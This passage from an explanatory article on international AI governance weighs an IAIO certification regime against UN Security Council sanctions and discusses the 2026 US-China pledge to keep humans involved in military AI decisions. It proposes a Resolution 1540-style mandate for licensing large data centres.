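The requirement that makes members enforce the rules would drive away a country that was willing to follow them. The IAIO could avoid this by recognising WAICO certificates that met its own standard, but it would need to audit WAICO's work. If it recognised them without checking, countries would choose the easier audit.

Most governments would rather not choose sides. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers were "joining everything".

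### What did Washington and Beijing agree in November?

The United States and China have started to discuss AI directly. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted new restrictions.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes no text of an agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

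The pledge is wider than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, since a human who approves hundreds of targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in the decision but may exercise little judgement. Neither government offered to let anyone check whether it was keeping the pledge.

Still, the talks dealt with military AI, which the IAIO would leave out. If the two countries accept limits on their armies, they will probably do so in a bargain with each other, where each can respond if the other cheats. The September and November meetings are a small start, and they don't commit either country to audits of its civilian developers.

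### Replacement or supplement?

Supporters of replacing the Council can point out that most countries are more like Selvia than like China or the United States. The Council would rarely take an interest in their AI regulators, and it could hardly sanction dozens of governments for hiring too few inspectors. Certification can deal with such faults early, with modest penalties and a clear way to end them. Council sanctions also rely on each country's customs officers and banks, so the two methods are less different in practice than they appear in the Charter. And the Council can't act against China or the United States anyway.

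Most frontier AI comes from the two leading countries, so a system that certifies 150 countries but can't restrain these two would leave the greatest risks largely to their own governments. It would also depend on the United States for most of the penalties, and it would not cover military AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Trager also led the work on the IAIO proposal.

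Some think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is to stop a technology from spreading while agreeing norms for its use, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. Market sanctions could support such an arrangement by keeping the most dangerous AI out of many countries while the United States and China continued to develop it under rules they set for themselves. That would be a considerable achievement, but it would not bind every state, as Council measures are meant to, and other governments may not accept it for long.

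Market sanctions can therefore replace the Council against small importers in ordinary cases, but not against China or the United States, though the Council is no more effective against those two countries.

Combining Council action with market pressure has better precedents than the proposals suggest. In 2001, the Council ordered every state to make terrorist financing a crime (resolution 1373), and in 2005 it urged all states to follow FATF's recommendations. The Council also banned rebel diamonds before the Kimberley Process began. In each case the Council gave authority to a general rule, while a smaller body worked out the details and markets supplied much of the pressure.

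Resolution 1540 of 2004 would be a useful model for AI. The Council adopted it unanimously, under Chapter VII, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It requires every state to have laws and export controls for this purpose. A similar resolution could require every state to license large data centres and keep dangerous models from criminal groups. The IAIO would audit the results, and members' trade laws would penalise countries that failed.

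The permanent members would have to agree only once, before anyone had accused a particular country. They also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Many states were slow to pass the laws that resolution 1540 required, partly because the Council attached no automatic penalty. Market sanctions could help to provide one. A country that had never joined the IAIO could no longer say that it had never accepted a duty to regulate AI.

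China and the United States would probably insist on excluding their military programmes, and either could still veto sanctions against itself. For them, the resolution would add a legal duty they had voted for. Their own courts, companies and trading partners could cite it, but nobody could force them to obey it.
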